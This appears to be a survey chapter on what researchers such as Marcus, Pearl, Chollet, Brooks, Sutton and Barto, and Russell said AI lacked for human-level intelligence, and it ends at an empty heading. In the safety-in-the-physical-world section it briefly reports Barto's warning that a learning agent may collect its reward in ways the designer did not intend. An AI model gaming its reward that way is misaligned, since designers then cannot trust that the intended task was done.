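A reviewer objected that people and the DQN weren't really doing the same task, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of other problems, many of them similar, while the DQN starts from nothing. The authors agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine would need comparable knowledge to learn like one.

Lake and his co-authors allowed that the knowledge might come from evolution, experience or a programmer, though other researchers disagreed sharply about whether it had to be innate. Their list is therefore compatible with very different methods, including training a conventional network on far more data. Some colleagues hoped that such training would be enough. Lake and his co-authors sympathized but doubted that this was realistic, because training only adjusts the weights of a fixed network, and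 acquiring these ingredients from scratch might require changes to the network's structure.

The authors did not include language among the ingredients, even though they thought machines lagged strikingly behind people in it. They reasoned that infants understand objects and agents before they master language, and that words get their meaning partly from this earlier understanding, so researchers should work on these foundations first. The developers of large language models later began with text instead.

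### The Newell Test

Anderson and Lebiere's list includes language. Newell drew up the original criteria in 1980 because he was frustrated that psychologists built separate theories of narrow phenomena and lost sight of the whole mind. Anderson and Lebiere condensed his criteria to twelve and used them to grade two theories, classical connectionism and their own ACT-R.

Classical connectionism refers to the relatively simple neural networks that psychologists had used to model the mind since the 1980s. ACT-R combines a memory for facts with a set of if-then rules. Facts are easier to retrieve when they have been used recently and often. When several rules fit the situation, ACT-R tends to favor those that have worked well before and take less time.

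| Criterion | Neural networks | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour, including almost any task a person could learn | Mixed | Better |
| Operating at human speed | Worse | Best |
| Behaviour that serves the system's needs | Better | Better |
| Using vast amounts of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with errors and the unexpected | Mixed | Better |
| Combining different kinds of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
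| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Self-awareness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
| Development from childhood | Better | Worse |
| An evolutionary origin | Worst | Worst |
| Realization in the brain | Best | Worse |

The grades compare each theory's results only with its other results. Anderson and Lebiere thought it improper to grade their own theory in competition with another, so each theory had to receive one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". A low grade shows where a theory most needed work, but not how much it needed. The table doesn't establish that the networks handled language better than ACT-R did.

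According to the paper, neural networks had trouble with large amounts of knowledge partly because learning something new could overwrite what they already knew, a problem known as catastrophic interference. They had also produced few convincing examples of inference or analogy. ACT-R could do both on a small scale, but the real challenge was to build one system that could handle all such combinations without being prepared for any of them. No ACT-R model had nearly as much knowledge as a person. ACT-R's treatment of language was fragmentary, and neither ACT-R nor neural networks explained how people monitor their own thinking.

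Unlike the others, the final three criteria concern where the human mind came from and what it runs on. A machine could presumably match people without having evolved, so a grade of "worst" for evolution indicates a gap in psychology rather than in AI. Development is harder to set aside for researchers who take the child as their standard. Anderson and Lebiere graded the networks well on development because the networks' gradual learning resembles the slow changes of childhood. But they marked the networks down on speed, partly because the number of training passes corresponded poorly to how people learn. Lake and colleagues repeated this complaint about training passes when they discussed Frostbite.

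## What did critics of deep learning say was missing?

Like Lake and colleagues, Marcus thought neural networks needed far too many examples. He saw this as one symptom of a broader weakness, which was that networks did well on cases close to their training data but began to fail on cases further away.

The simplest demonstration came from experiments that Marcus ran in 1997. He trained small networks to repeat whatever number he gave them. Each input and output unit stood for one binary digit, so the number 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. He trained them only on even numbers. They could then repeat some even numbers they hadn't seen, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on every odd number, answering 14 when given 15, for example.

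In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Even numbers all end in 0, so during training the correct output for the last unit was always "off", and the networks learned to leave it off. Adding units or layers didn't help. The answer 14 was consistent with the training examples, which also fit the rule "repeat the number but make the last digit 0". But a person would assume that the task was to repeat the number. Marcus thought people could generalize this way because they represent such rules with variables, as in algebra, where x can stand for any number. He and his colleagues had found that even seven-month-old infants could learn a simple abstract rule in two minutes and apply it to words they had never heard.

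### Marcus's ten challenges

The 2018 paper lists ten challenges for deep learning. Some are abilities the networks lacked, and others are complaints an engineer might make about any unreliable tool.

| Challenge | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a lot of data | People who hear once that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 know whether they have one | Missing ability |
| Transfers little to new situations | A game-playing network fails when the game changes slightly | Missing ability |
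| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", one clause sits inside another | Missing ability |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" have different consequences | Missing ability |
| Is not transparent | Doctors can't see why a network reached a diagnosis | Engineering complaint |
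| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Networks that predict falling towers get no help from Newton's laws | Partly both |
| Cannot tell causation from correlation | Taller children know more words, but growing taller doesn't teach them words | Missing ability |
| Assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, missed the peak of the 2013 season | Partly both |
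| Cannot be fully trusted | A network mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Engineering complaint |
| Is hard to engineer with | A system that works in one setting comes with no guarantee for the next | Engineering complaint |

The engineering complaints are less relevant to what human-level intelligence requires. People are opaque too. For example, a doctor can't report which nerve cells produced a diagnosis. Marcus wasn't sure how much opacity would matter in the long run.

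Much of the list was old. Chauvet compared it with philosophers' criticisms of AI from around 1958 and 1988 and found only one new item, the explicit demand for an understanding of cause and effect. Even that had a precedent, because defenders of symbolic AI had argued in the 1980s that their rules could capture causal inferences.

Marcus also described an ability outside the ten challenges, that of setting one's own goals and reasoning out how to reach them. His daughter, for example, had recently decided to climb through the gap between the seat and the back of a chair, and had to work out how to get her arm through after the rest of her body. He thought major progress might follow if machines had this ability.

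### Evidence from altered tests

Marcus relied heavily on experiments in which researchers trained a system in the usual way and then changed the test.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a widely shared video of DeepMind's DQN system playing the game, the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the bricks is the best tactic. Marcus doubted that it had any concept of a wall or a tunnel. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, had trained A3C, a successor to the DQN, on the standard game and then tested it on altered versions without further training. When they raised the paddle by a few pixels, A3C averaged 0.6 points if it received only the screen image, and 11.1 if it also received labels showing which pixels belonged to which kinds of object. Their own system averaged 41.4. When they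 put a wall across the middle of the screen, A3C averaged 9.6 with the image alone and 8.0 with the labels, and their system averaged 35.2.

Their system was model-based. It learned, for example, what happens when the ball hits a brick, and raising the paddle doesn't change that. A3C, like the DQN, was model-free and would have had to train again.

The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues gave no score for A3C on the unaltered game, so their results don't show how far its performance fell. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, about an hour of play at Atari speed and far less than the DQN had on Frostbite. Marcus added that Kansky and colleagues' system apparently couldn't play the wide range of games that DeepMind's could.

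In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) altered a reading test in which the answer to each question is a string of words in a Wikipedia paragraph. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence to the paragraph saying that quarterback Jeff Dean wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the system answered Jeff Dean. To make such sentences, a program changed the names and numbers in the question, supplied a false answer and turned the result into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

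Mean accuracy over sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%, counting partial credit for answers that overlapped with the right one. People's accuracy fell from 93% to 80%. Both falls were partly due to the procedure, because Jia and Liang tried up to five added sentences per question and counted the worst result. When they added just one, chosen at random, people scored 89% and the systems averaged about 47%. The systems seemed to pick sentences that shared words with the question, whether or not those sentences answered it. This weakness did not originate with deep learning, since one of the sixteen systems was a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, and its score also fell by more than half.

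### "Jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) ran the test closest to Marcus's complaint about hierarchy. They tested whether a network has the compositionality that lets someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understand "dax twice" or "sing and dax".

Lake and Baroni built a small artificial language of 13 words, which form 20,910 commands. A network has to translate each command into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. They trained 180 versions of the recurrent networks then common in machine translation, which process a sentence one word at a time. They varied which commands they used for training.

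| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

The networks were good at new commands that mixed familiar pieces in familiar ways. One network trained on a random 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. "Turn left" was also easy, because the action of turning left occurs within many other commands, such as "walk left". But the jumping action occurred in training only in the command "jump", and the networks failed to learn that "jump twice" relates to "jump" as "walk twice" relates to "walk".

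The networks could learn to combine "jump" with other words if they were given examples. When Lake and Baroni added eight commands that did this to the training set, accuracy on the other "jump" combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%. A network that had learned the rule for "twice" would not have needed these examples. The mistakes also looked unlike those of someone who knew the rules. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

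One objection to the test was that a network that has met "jump" only on its own has little reason to treat it as the same sort of word as "walk". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) answered this by testing new combinations of words that the networks already knew well, and it confirmed the original conclusion. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues made a different criticism in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018). They reversed the task, asking networks to turn actions back into commands, and found that networks that did well in the original direction did not necessarily do well in reverse. A high score on the original test is therefore weak evidence of compositionality, but this criticism does little to explain a score as low as 1.2%.

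### Pearl's three levels

Marcus mostly described what networks had so far failed to do. Pearl argued that a network trained only on passive observations could not answer certain questions, however much data it had. He sorted questions into three levels, known as the ladder of causation.

| Level | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? |
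| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that cured my headache? |

In Pearl's notation, association is P(y | x), the probability of y when we see x. Intervention is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when we make x happen. A counterfactual is the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that something else actually happened. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

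A small invented example shows why. Suppose 200 people have the same illness and half of them take a drug. These are the numbers who recover:

| | High blood pressure | Low blood pressure | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 40 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 58 of 100 |
| Did not take it | 8 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 72 of 100 |

Should the next patient take the drug? Suppose that doctors measured everyone's blood pressure beforehand and gave the drug mostly to people whose pressure was high. High blood pressure then makes people both more likely to get the drug and less likely to recover, which makes the drug look worse than it is. To correct for this, Pearl's formula takes the recovery rate at each level of blood pressure, z, and weights it by how common that level is among all the patients:

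P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over z.

Half of the 200 people have high blood pressure. The chance of recovery is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% with the drug and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% without it, so the drug raises the chance by 10 percentage points.

But suppose that chance decided who took the drug, and that the drug raises blood pressure. The high blood pressure is then part of the harm the drug does, and correcting for it would hide that harm. The right comparison is between the 58% who recovered with the drug and the 72% who recovered without it, so the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 14 percentage points.

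The numbers are identical in both stories. Data on a million more patients would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which story is true. Somebody who knows when the doctors measured blood pressure could tell at once, but the table doesn't record how its numbers came about. Pearl wanted machines to hold such knowledge in a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

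An experiment can settle the question about the drug, but it can't settle every counterfactual. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide who gets a drug, and 70% recover with it and 60% without. The drug might cure 10% of patients and harm nobody, or it might cure 40% and prevent another 30% from recovering. Both would produce the same totals. In the first case, a patient who took the drug and stayed ill would have stayed ill without it too. In the second, that patient would have recovered without it. Courts face this kind of question when they decide whether somebody's action caused an injury.

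Pearl's seven tasks are all uses of causal models:

- stating causal assumptions so that others can inspect and test them
- predicting the effects of interventions despite hidden common causes
- answering counterfactual questions about individuals
- separating direct effects from indirect ones
- adapting to changed conditions and unrepresentative samples
- recovering from missing data
- narrowing down which causal models fit the data

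Pearl's seven tasks depend on the ability to reason with a causal model, but the tasks themselves are closer to a toolkit for scientists. Pearl wrote that only a few leading scientists could express "mud does not cause rain" as an equation, yet anyone who has seen rain knows it. A machine could match most people without performing several of the tasks, at least in Pearl's formal sense.

Pearl's list also overlaps with Marcus's more than the headings suggest. Marcus treated transfer and causation as separate challenges, while Pearl thought that a system couldn't cope with a changed environment unless it knew which causes had changed. On that view, systems failed on altered Breakout games because they lacked causal understanding.

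Pearl's argument is sound for a system that only observes, but it does not cover one that acts and sees the results. Pearl noted that children learn about interventions by playing with things. The argument also has little bearing on a system trained on text, because text includes the results of experiments and people's beliefs about causes. Pearl allowed deep learning one role in his scheme, because a network can be very good at estimating the quantities in a formula once a causal model has supplied the right one.

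### Chollet's measure and the ARC puzzles

Chollet thought that the AI systems of the time were brittle and data-hungry, that small departures from their training confused them, and that they couldn't take on new tasks without a lot of help from researchers. His definition of intelligence turns these complaints into one quantity. In outline, a system's score on a task is

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

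averaged over a chosen range of tasks and weighted by how much we value each. Prior knowledge is what the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is high when the system has to handle situations that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

Chollet's measure of intelligence compares a system's skill with the prior knowledge and experience it needed to acquire that skill. Suppose two systems become equally good at a game, and each starts with 10 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90, the first counts as five times as intelligent, because it used 20 units in total and the other used 100. A program whose developers wrote a winning strategy into it would score close to zero, however well it played. Chollet used this reasoning to explain why a chess champion seems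 intelligent and a chess program may not. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, but a program's skill can come from its developers' ability to learn.

Chollet's definition has to specify a range of tasks because no system is good at learning everything. For example, people can find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule when they look for the longest route. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports Chollet's definition but questions whether it captures everything people mean by intelligence.

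Chollet defined the terms of his formula using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general. For a practical test, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three example input grids with their correct outputs. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, getting every square right within three attempts. The grids use ten colours and can be up to 30 squares wide and high.

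In one puzzle, each input grid contains several small shapes, some of them more than once, and the output is whichever shape appears most often. The solver isn't told this rule. It has to group the coloured squares into separate objects, recognize when shapes in different places are the same, count them, compare the totals, and draw the most common shape on a grid of the right size. A program written for this puzzle would be useless for another one, which asks for the continuation of a diagonal line that bounces off red obstacles.

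Chollet based the design on the formula. He limited experience by giving only a few examples, making every puzzle different, and keeping 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. He limited prior knowledge to what psychologists think infants have or soon develop, which is a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles use no language or facts about the world, so they don't test the common sense that Davis and Marcus wrote about.

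At the time, Chollet believed that no existing machine learning method could make progress on ARC. He expected progress to come from programs that write short programs, trying combinations of basic operations until one turns every example input into its output. He had less evidence about how well people could do, because he had not yet tested a large sample. Three people with high IQs had attempted the puzzles, and each puzzle had been solved by at least one of them.

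Chollet also acknowledged that he had not shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else, and he warned that a program might find some unintelligent shortcut. He compared his hopes to those of Newell, who had expected in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to much broader abilities. Limiting the examples also doesn't limit how much computing a system uses on each puzzle, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. Chollet already thought in 2019 that an interactive test would be better, with a score based on how much feedback the test-taker needed.

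### Brooks's seven hard things

Brooks judged AI by whether it could do a job. He imagined two machines, a robot that looks after an elderly person at home and a planner that could design, for example, a dialysis ward. He then picked seven things these machines would need to do that AI could hardly do. He said that he could have chosen others and that the items later in his list were more speculative.

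| Item | Kind | What Brooks thought was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Real perception | Ability | Seeing colours and shapes correctly as the light changes |
| Real manipulation | Ability | Handling varied, fragile or floppy objects |
| Reading a book | Task | Common sense to fill in what the writer leaves out |
| Diagnosing and repairing things | Task | Imagining what might have gone wrong |
| Relating human and robot behaviour to maps | Task | Simulating how people would move through a space |
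| Writing or debugging a program | Task | Working out what a piece of code is for |
| Bonding with humans | Closer to a relationship | Empathy between person and machine |

Brooks included perception on his list despite the success of image classifiers. Researchers had put a few strips of black and white tape on a stop sign, and a vision system for a self-driving car classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People would notice that the sign was red. But a red object doesn't always produce red pixels in a camera, and the human visual system has to infer the colour from shadows and surroundings. Brooks guessed that human perception uses about a hundred such tricks.

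Robot manipulation had hardly advanced in practice. In 1977 Brooks programmed a robot arm whose hand was two parallel fingers that slid together and apart, and forty years later his company was selling a hand with the same basic design. Warehouse robots could bring shelves of goods to a worker, but a person still had to pick out each item and pack it. Brooks noted that a person with a cheap plastic grabber is more dexterous than any robot hand ever made. The grabber has only two fingers and no sense of touch, so the person's advantage must come largely from better control.

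Computer programming is also on the list, and Brooks was especially pessimistic about it. He thought AI systems were about as far as possible from reading, improving and writing code, "not even in the same galaxy". To show what reading code involves, he took a short routine that reverses a list, replaced its descriptive names with single letters, and sent it to two colleagues. One ran it repeatedly and worked out only that it moved along a list. The other guessed its purpose and confirmed the guess on paper. Both found the code easy to follow once Brooks restored the names. Programmers understand code partly from names and comments that have no effect on what the computer does, and Brooks said the debugging programs of the time mostly ignored the names.

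Four of the seven items are tasks, and Brooks thought machines couldn't do them mainly because they lacked two abilities, common sense and a general capacity to simulate the world in one's head. But a machine may do a task without the ability that people use for it. In 1961 a program by James Slagle did better than MIT undergraduates on a first-year calculus exam, and nobody concluded that it could earn a degree. Brooks was "supremely confident" that a program able to meet all the requirements for an MIT degree was more than fifty years away. He thought exam results were poor evidence of general competence in machines, because examiners design their questions for people, who can rarely answer them without understanding the subject. Brooks set four goals, based on what children can do, for research he wanted others to begin at once.

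## What did reinforcement learning researchers say was missing?

Reinforcement learning researchers described weaknesses in their own methods, while the critics mostly described weaknesses in other people's. In the "Remaining Issues" section of their textbook, Sutton and Barto guessed at six things AI would still need even if everything earlier in the book worked.

They had in mind a system that learns online, adjusting itself after every step. A network that classifies photographs usually learns once, from a fixed collection, and engineers then leave its weights unchanged, so several of the six issues hardly arise.

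### Learning without overwriting

Deep networks learn poorly online because they keep all their knowledge in the same weights, so new learning tends to replace old learning instead of adding to it. Anderson and Lebiere had given neural networks a lower mark in 2003 for this problem, called catastrophic interference.

Suppose a cleaning robot predicts how many minutes a room will take. It adds one weight if the room is large and another if it has a carpet. Both weights start at zero. When a prediction is wrong, the robot changes every weight it used by the same amount, until the prediction is right. The lounge is large and carpeted and takes 30 minutes, while the kitchen is large, has no carpet, and takes 10.

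| After learning about | Weight for "large" | Weight for "carpet" | Prediction for lounge | Prediction for kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lounge | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| The kitchen | 10 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| The lounge again | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30 | 12.5 |
| The kitchen again | 10 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 10 |

Learning about the kitchen spoiled the prediction for the lounge, because both predictions use the weight for large rooms. Weights of 10 and 20 would suit both rooms. The robot would approach those weights if it kept alternating between the rooms, since its error on the lounge halves each time. But a robot working in the kitchen gets only kitchen examples. In the same way, a network that learns a second game can lose its skill at the first.

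The usual remedy is to store old experiences and mix them with new ones, as DeepMind's Atari system did. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) traces this idea to a theory of memory in which the hippocampus, a part of the brain, records an event after a single exposure and replays it to the neocortex during sleep and rest. Sutton and Barto considered replay a workaround, like training on large fixed data sets or pooling the experience of several agents. They saw no reason the limitation should be permanent, but said nobody had yet removed it while keeping the advantages of deep learning.

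Hassabis and colleagues were more hopeful about continual learning, which means adding new knowledge after training without losing the old. They cited a method called elastic weight consolidation. After a network learns a task, the method estimates how much each weight matters to that task. The more a weight matters, the more strongly the method holds it near its old value while the network learns the next task. They wrote that this supported continual learning at large scale. Sutton and Barto may have been less impressed because the method, as described, protects one finished task from the next, and an online learner's experience isn't clearly divided into tasks.

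### Finding the right features

Sutton and Barto's second issue is how a system can learn features that make its later learning faster. The cleaning robot learned quickly because somebody had already chosen to describe rooms by size and carpet. With only a camera image, it would have had to find useful features itself. Researchers had worked on this problem since the 1950s and 1960s, and Sutton and Barto conceded that it might have no solution. Some colleagues thought deep learning had already solved it, but Sutton and Barto were unconvinced.

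They suggested giving the system extra things to predict. A network can have one shared body and several outputs, one for the main task and others for side tasks, such as predicting how the pixels on a screen will change. Training then adjusts the shared body using the errors from every task. A robot that learns to predict its own sensor readings a few seconds ahead might learn part of the concept of an object, which would help it with many other tasks. In many experiments, side tasks had greatly sped up learning on the main task.

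An agent also has to keep track of things it can't currently see, such as whether it left a door open behind it. Sutton and Barto described this as maintaining a summary of the past:

Sₜ₊₁ = u(Sₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁).

Here S is the summary, A is the agent's action, O is what it observes next, and u is the rule for updating the summary. An ideal summary loses nothing useful, so if two different histories lead to the same summary, they also give the same probabilities for whatever happens next. Real agents would have to use an approximation, and a large part of the problem is learning a good u.

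### Planning with a learned model

The third issue is how to plan with a model that the system has learned. Suppose the cleaning robot has to get from the lounge to its charger. It has learned that the hall is 2 minutes from the lounge and 3 from the charger, and that the kitchen is 1 minute from the lounge and 6 from the charger. It adds up the times and goes through the hall, which takes 5 minutes instead of 7.

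Somebody puts a thick rug in the hall, and getting from the hall to the charger now takes 9 minutes. The robot changes that one number in its model. The next time it is in the lounge, it compares 2 + 9 = 11 minutes through the hall with 7 minutes through the kitchen, and takes the kitchen route.

A simple model-free robot stores only an estimate of the total time for each choice. When it reaches the hall, it updates its estimate for leaving the lounge, using the estimate stored for the hall. On the first slow trip the hall estimate is still 3 minutes, so the lounge estimate stays at 5. The robot takes the slow route again, and only then raises the lounge estimate to 11. If it adjusts its estimates gradually, as such systems usually do, it needs even more slow trips.

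Planning had worked extremely well in chess and Go, but there programmers could supply the model, because the rules determine exactly what each move does. Systems that learned a model from data and then planned with it were rare. Sutton's Dyna (1991) did so using a table with a separate entry for each situation, which is impractical when situations are camera images.

Small errors in a learned model also add up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all of a 100-step sequence right only about 37% of the time. Extra detail can make planning worse too, because the robot gains little from searching through unimportant results of actions it will probably never take. Sutton and Barto wanted systems to check which parts of their models helped them plan, and said researchers had not yet dealt with these problems.

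### Choosing tasks and being curious

Sutton and Barto wanted learning systems to set some of their own tasks, which engineers normally set for them. Some of these tasks would help with later problems that nobody had yet specified.

A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, could learn to predict whether its battery will run out before it gets back to the charger. The answer depends on the size of the house and the age of the battery, so the robot is in a better position to learn it than the designer is to program it. But somebody still has to think of the question. Sutton and Barto wrote such questions in a general form, as the expected value of

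C₁ + γ₁C₂ + γ₁γ₂C₃ + …

if the robot behaves in a particular way. C is whatever the robot is adding up. Each γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation it has reached, and a γ of 0 ends the count. For the battery question, C is 1 when the battery dies and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 until the robot reaches the charger or the battery dies. The sum is then the probability of running out on the way. If C is reward instead, the formula gives the ordinary values that reinforcement learning systems estimate. Researchers were still choosing the signal, the behaviour and the stopping rule by hand, and Sutton and Barto wanted the machine to choose them.

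Curiosity would help an agent decide what to do when there is no external reward. One way to imitate curiosity is to reward the agent for learning progress. Suppose a robot's prediction error falls from 10 to 6 in an unfamiliar room but stays at 10 for the static on a broken television. The robot earns 4 points in the room and nothing for watching the static. A reward for surprise alone might keep it watching the static. Sutton and Barto compared the behaviour they hoped for to play, in which an agent learns skills that later prove useful.

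Sutton had proposed this agenda before AlphaGo's victory. His slides for *Creating Human-level AI* predate that victory, since they extrapolate from past progress to a computer world champion at Go in 2025. They list representation, planning and curiosity among the problems to solve once robots can learn efficiently online. Sutton thought that solving these problems might supply all the general principles needed for human-level AI, which he gave a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

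Like Pearl, Sutton and Barto listed problems that suited their own tools, but they didn't say the tools had solved them. They wrote that combining their methods for learning the effects of extended actions was still beyond the state of the art.

### Learning safely outside a simulator

The sixth issue is how to make learning agents acceptably safe in the physical world. Safety is more a condition for using a system than an ability, but the need for it helps explain why researchers had tested the other issues so little outside laboratories.

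Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an article about the field's history and challenges, notes that the field's most notable applications had learned in simulations. His student Robert Crites trained lift controllers for a ten-storey building on 60,000 hours of simulated operation each. This took four days on a computer, but would have taken almost seven years in a real building, with passengers waiting while the controllers made their early mistakes. The controllers beat the best existing rules that Barto knew of, but only in simulation, because nobody installed one.

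A learning agent may also collect its reward in ways the designer didn't intend, which Barto compared to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for. Rewarding the intended result doesn't always work either. In a gliding simulation that Sutton and Barto describe, researchers first rewarded the system at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, and it failed to learn. It succeeded when they rewarded it every second according to the speed and acceleration of the rising air.

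### Ideas from neuroscience

Hassabis and colleagues reasoned that human-level intelligence is hard to find by searching all possible programs, and that the brain is the only proof that it can exist. They therefore recommended studying the brain for ideas. They listed four abilities for future work to develop: understanding the physical world, learning efficiently, transferring knowledge, and using imagination to plan.

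They drew the first two partly from Lake and colleagues, whose Characters Challenge they describe, so their agreement with the cognitive scientists on those two is not independent. But they were more encouraged by recent neural networks. One network could predict the paths of bouncing balls, given a list of the objects and their relations. Another could see a single unfamiliar character and produce new versions of it.

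In their example of transfer, a person who can drive a car, use a laptop and chair a committee can usually cope with an unfamiliar vehicle, operating system or social situation. DeepMind's progressive networks could use what they had learned in one video game to learn another faster. Each new task added a network that could draw on the old ones, which stayed unchanged. This prevented earlier learning from being overwritten, but the system grew with each task. With the same approach, a robot arm that had practised in simulation needed much less training in the real world. How people transfer more abstract knowledge was still unknown, and neuroscientists had hardly studied it.

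Hassabis and colleagues looked to animals for examples of imagination. When scrub jays hide food, they take into account the conditions in which they will probably recover it. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, its hippocampal activity resembles the activity that occurs later as it runs along one of the paths, as if it were trying out the routes in advance. These examples are suggestive, but they don't show how to build a planner. Hassabis and colleagues thought a general solution would require learning a rich model from experience, without researchers building in the important knowledge by hand.

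They added that human planning is "jumpy". People think about the end of a journey, a few choices along the way and the next small movement, and skip most of the steps in between. The researchers thought that perhaps the hardest challenge in AI was to build an agent that could plan on several levels, be truly creative and solve problems that people can't.

### Russell's four breakthroughs

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) looked for gaps by imagining that the leading AI researchers combined all their best ideas in one system, with unlimited resources. He expected it to fail in the real world and named four conceptual breakthroughs that would still be needed. After these, he thought there might be more to discover, but "not very many more".

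The first was language with common sense. A school test asks which surface is best for a roller-skate race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. To answer, a machine must work out that people will wear the skates and that the surface is for skating on, not for spectators to sit on. A machine could learn such facts by reading, but it needs many of them to read. NELL, the web-reading program that Davis and Marcus had criticized, collected more than 120 million beliefs between 2010 and 2018 but assigned high confidence to only 3% of them. One of its beliefs was that Nepal is also known as the United States. Russell suspected that many smaller improvements might solve this problem, and in February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council (2020) that he expected researchers to figure out language in the coming decade.

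The second was cumulative learning of concepts and theories. In 2015 the LIGO detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding black holes. Physicists recognized the signal because they had already calculated its shape from general relativity, which rested on centuries of earlier concepts such as mass and acceleration. Russell thought it hopeless to expect a network to reach this result from raw sensory data in one step.

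Part of the difficulty is knowing which data to use. People know before taking any measurements that the day of the week helps predict traffic on a bridge but not the strength of a gravitational wave. Another part is inventing concepts. Suppose a robot watches backgammon and notices that players sometimes move three or four pieces instead of one or two. It could memorize the six rolls that allow this, from two ones to two sixes. With the concept of a double, it would need only one short rule. Programs could already invent concepts like this in simple cases, but more complex theories involved far too many possible concepts to try.

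### Discovering actions

The third breakthrough, and in Russell's opinion the most important, was the discovery of actions at several levels of abstraction. He estimated that doing a PhD takes about a trillion motor commands. A student plans to write a chapter, then to finish a paragraph, and works out the finger movements only when typing. Russell made the same point in the getAbstract interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, where he said that AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work involves tens of millions of motor decisions.

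Larger actions make planning possible because they shorten the plan. With two choices at each step, there are 4,096 possible plans of 12 steps and about 10³⁰ of 100 steps. People inherit many of these larger actions from their culture. In 1910, someone who wanted to travel by plane had to do research, write letters and negotiate with aviation pioneers, whereas a traveller today buys a ticket.

Researchers already had algorithms that could plan with such actions if somebody supplied the actions. Sutton and Barto described a standard form, the option, which consists of a rule for acting and a rule for when to stop. The agent can treat the whole sequence of steps as a single choice. Russell said the field still lacked a method for creating the actions.

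Russell's test case was a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors. Engineers could train it to stand up by rewarding it for getting its head further from the ground, but they would be using their own knowledge of what standing up is. Russell wanted the robot to discover for itself that standing up is worth learning, because it prepares the robot to walk, shake hands or see over a wall. He thought the answer could come at any time, perhaps just from combining existing ideas. DeepMind had claimed in 2018 that a system playing the video game *Quake III* had learned to represent events on more than one timescale. Russell wasn't sure what the claim meant, but said it sounded like progress.

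### Deciding what to think about

Metareasoning means deciding what to think about and for how long. It matters because even a fast machine can't consider everything. Suppose a Go program estimates its chance of winning at 60% after one move, 58% after another and 5% after a third. More analysis of the third move is probably wasted, since it is unlikely to change the program's choice. Analysing the first two further might change it, but the program should stop when the likely improvement is no longer worth the time.

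AlphaGo made choices of this kind. For each move it did millions or billions of small calculations, each time choosing a line of play to extend and evaluating the resulting position. This was manageable because the calculations were all of one kind. Russell guessed that Lee Sedol did no more than a few thousand calculations per move, but of many kinds. A human player can divide the board into separate battles, set a goal such as keeping a group of stones alive, and rule out a whole class of moves because they ignore a serious threat. Russell wrote that nobody knew how to organize such varied thinking in a machine or divide the machine's time among the different kinds of calculation.

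The problem is larger outside games, where an agent can do almost anything next and no one tells it which problem it is working on. McCarthy had similarly asked for programs that could evaluate their own use of computing time. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), written after GPT-3, still named language, long-term decisions and the cumulative use of knowledge as areas that needed breakthroughs, but didn't mention metareasoning.

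### The time between problems

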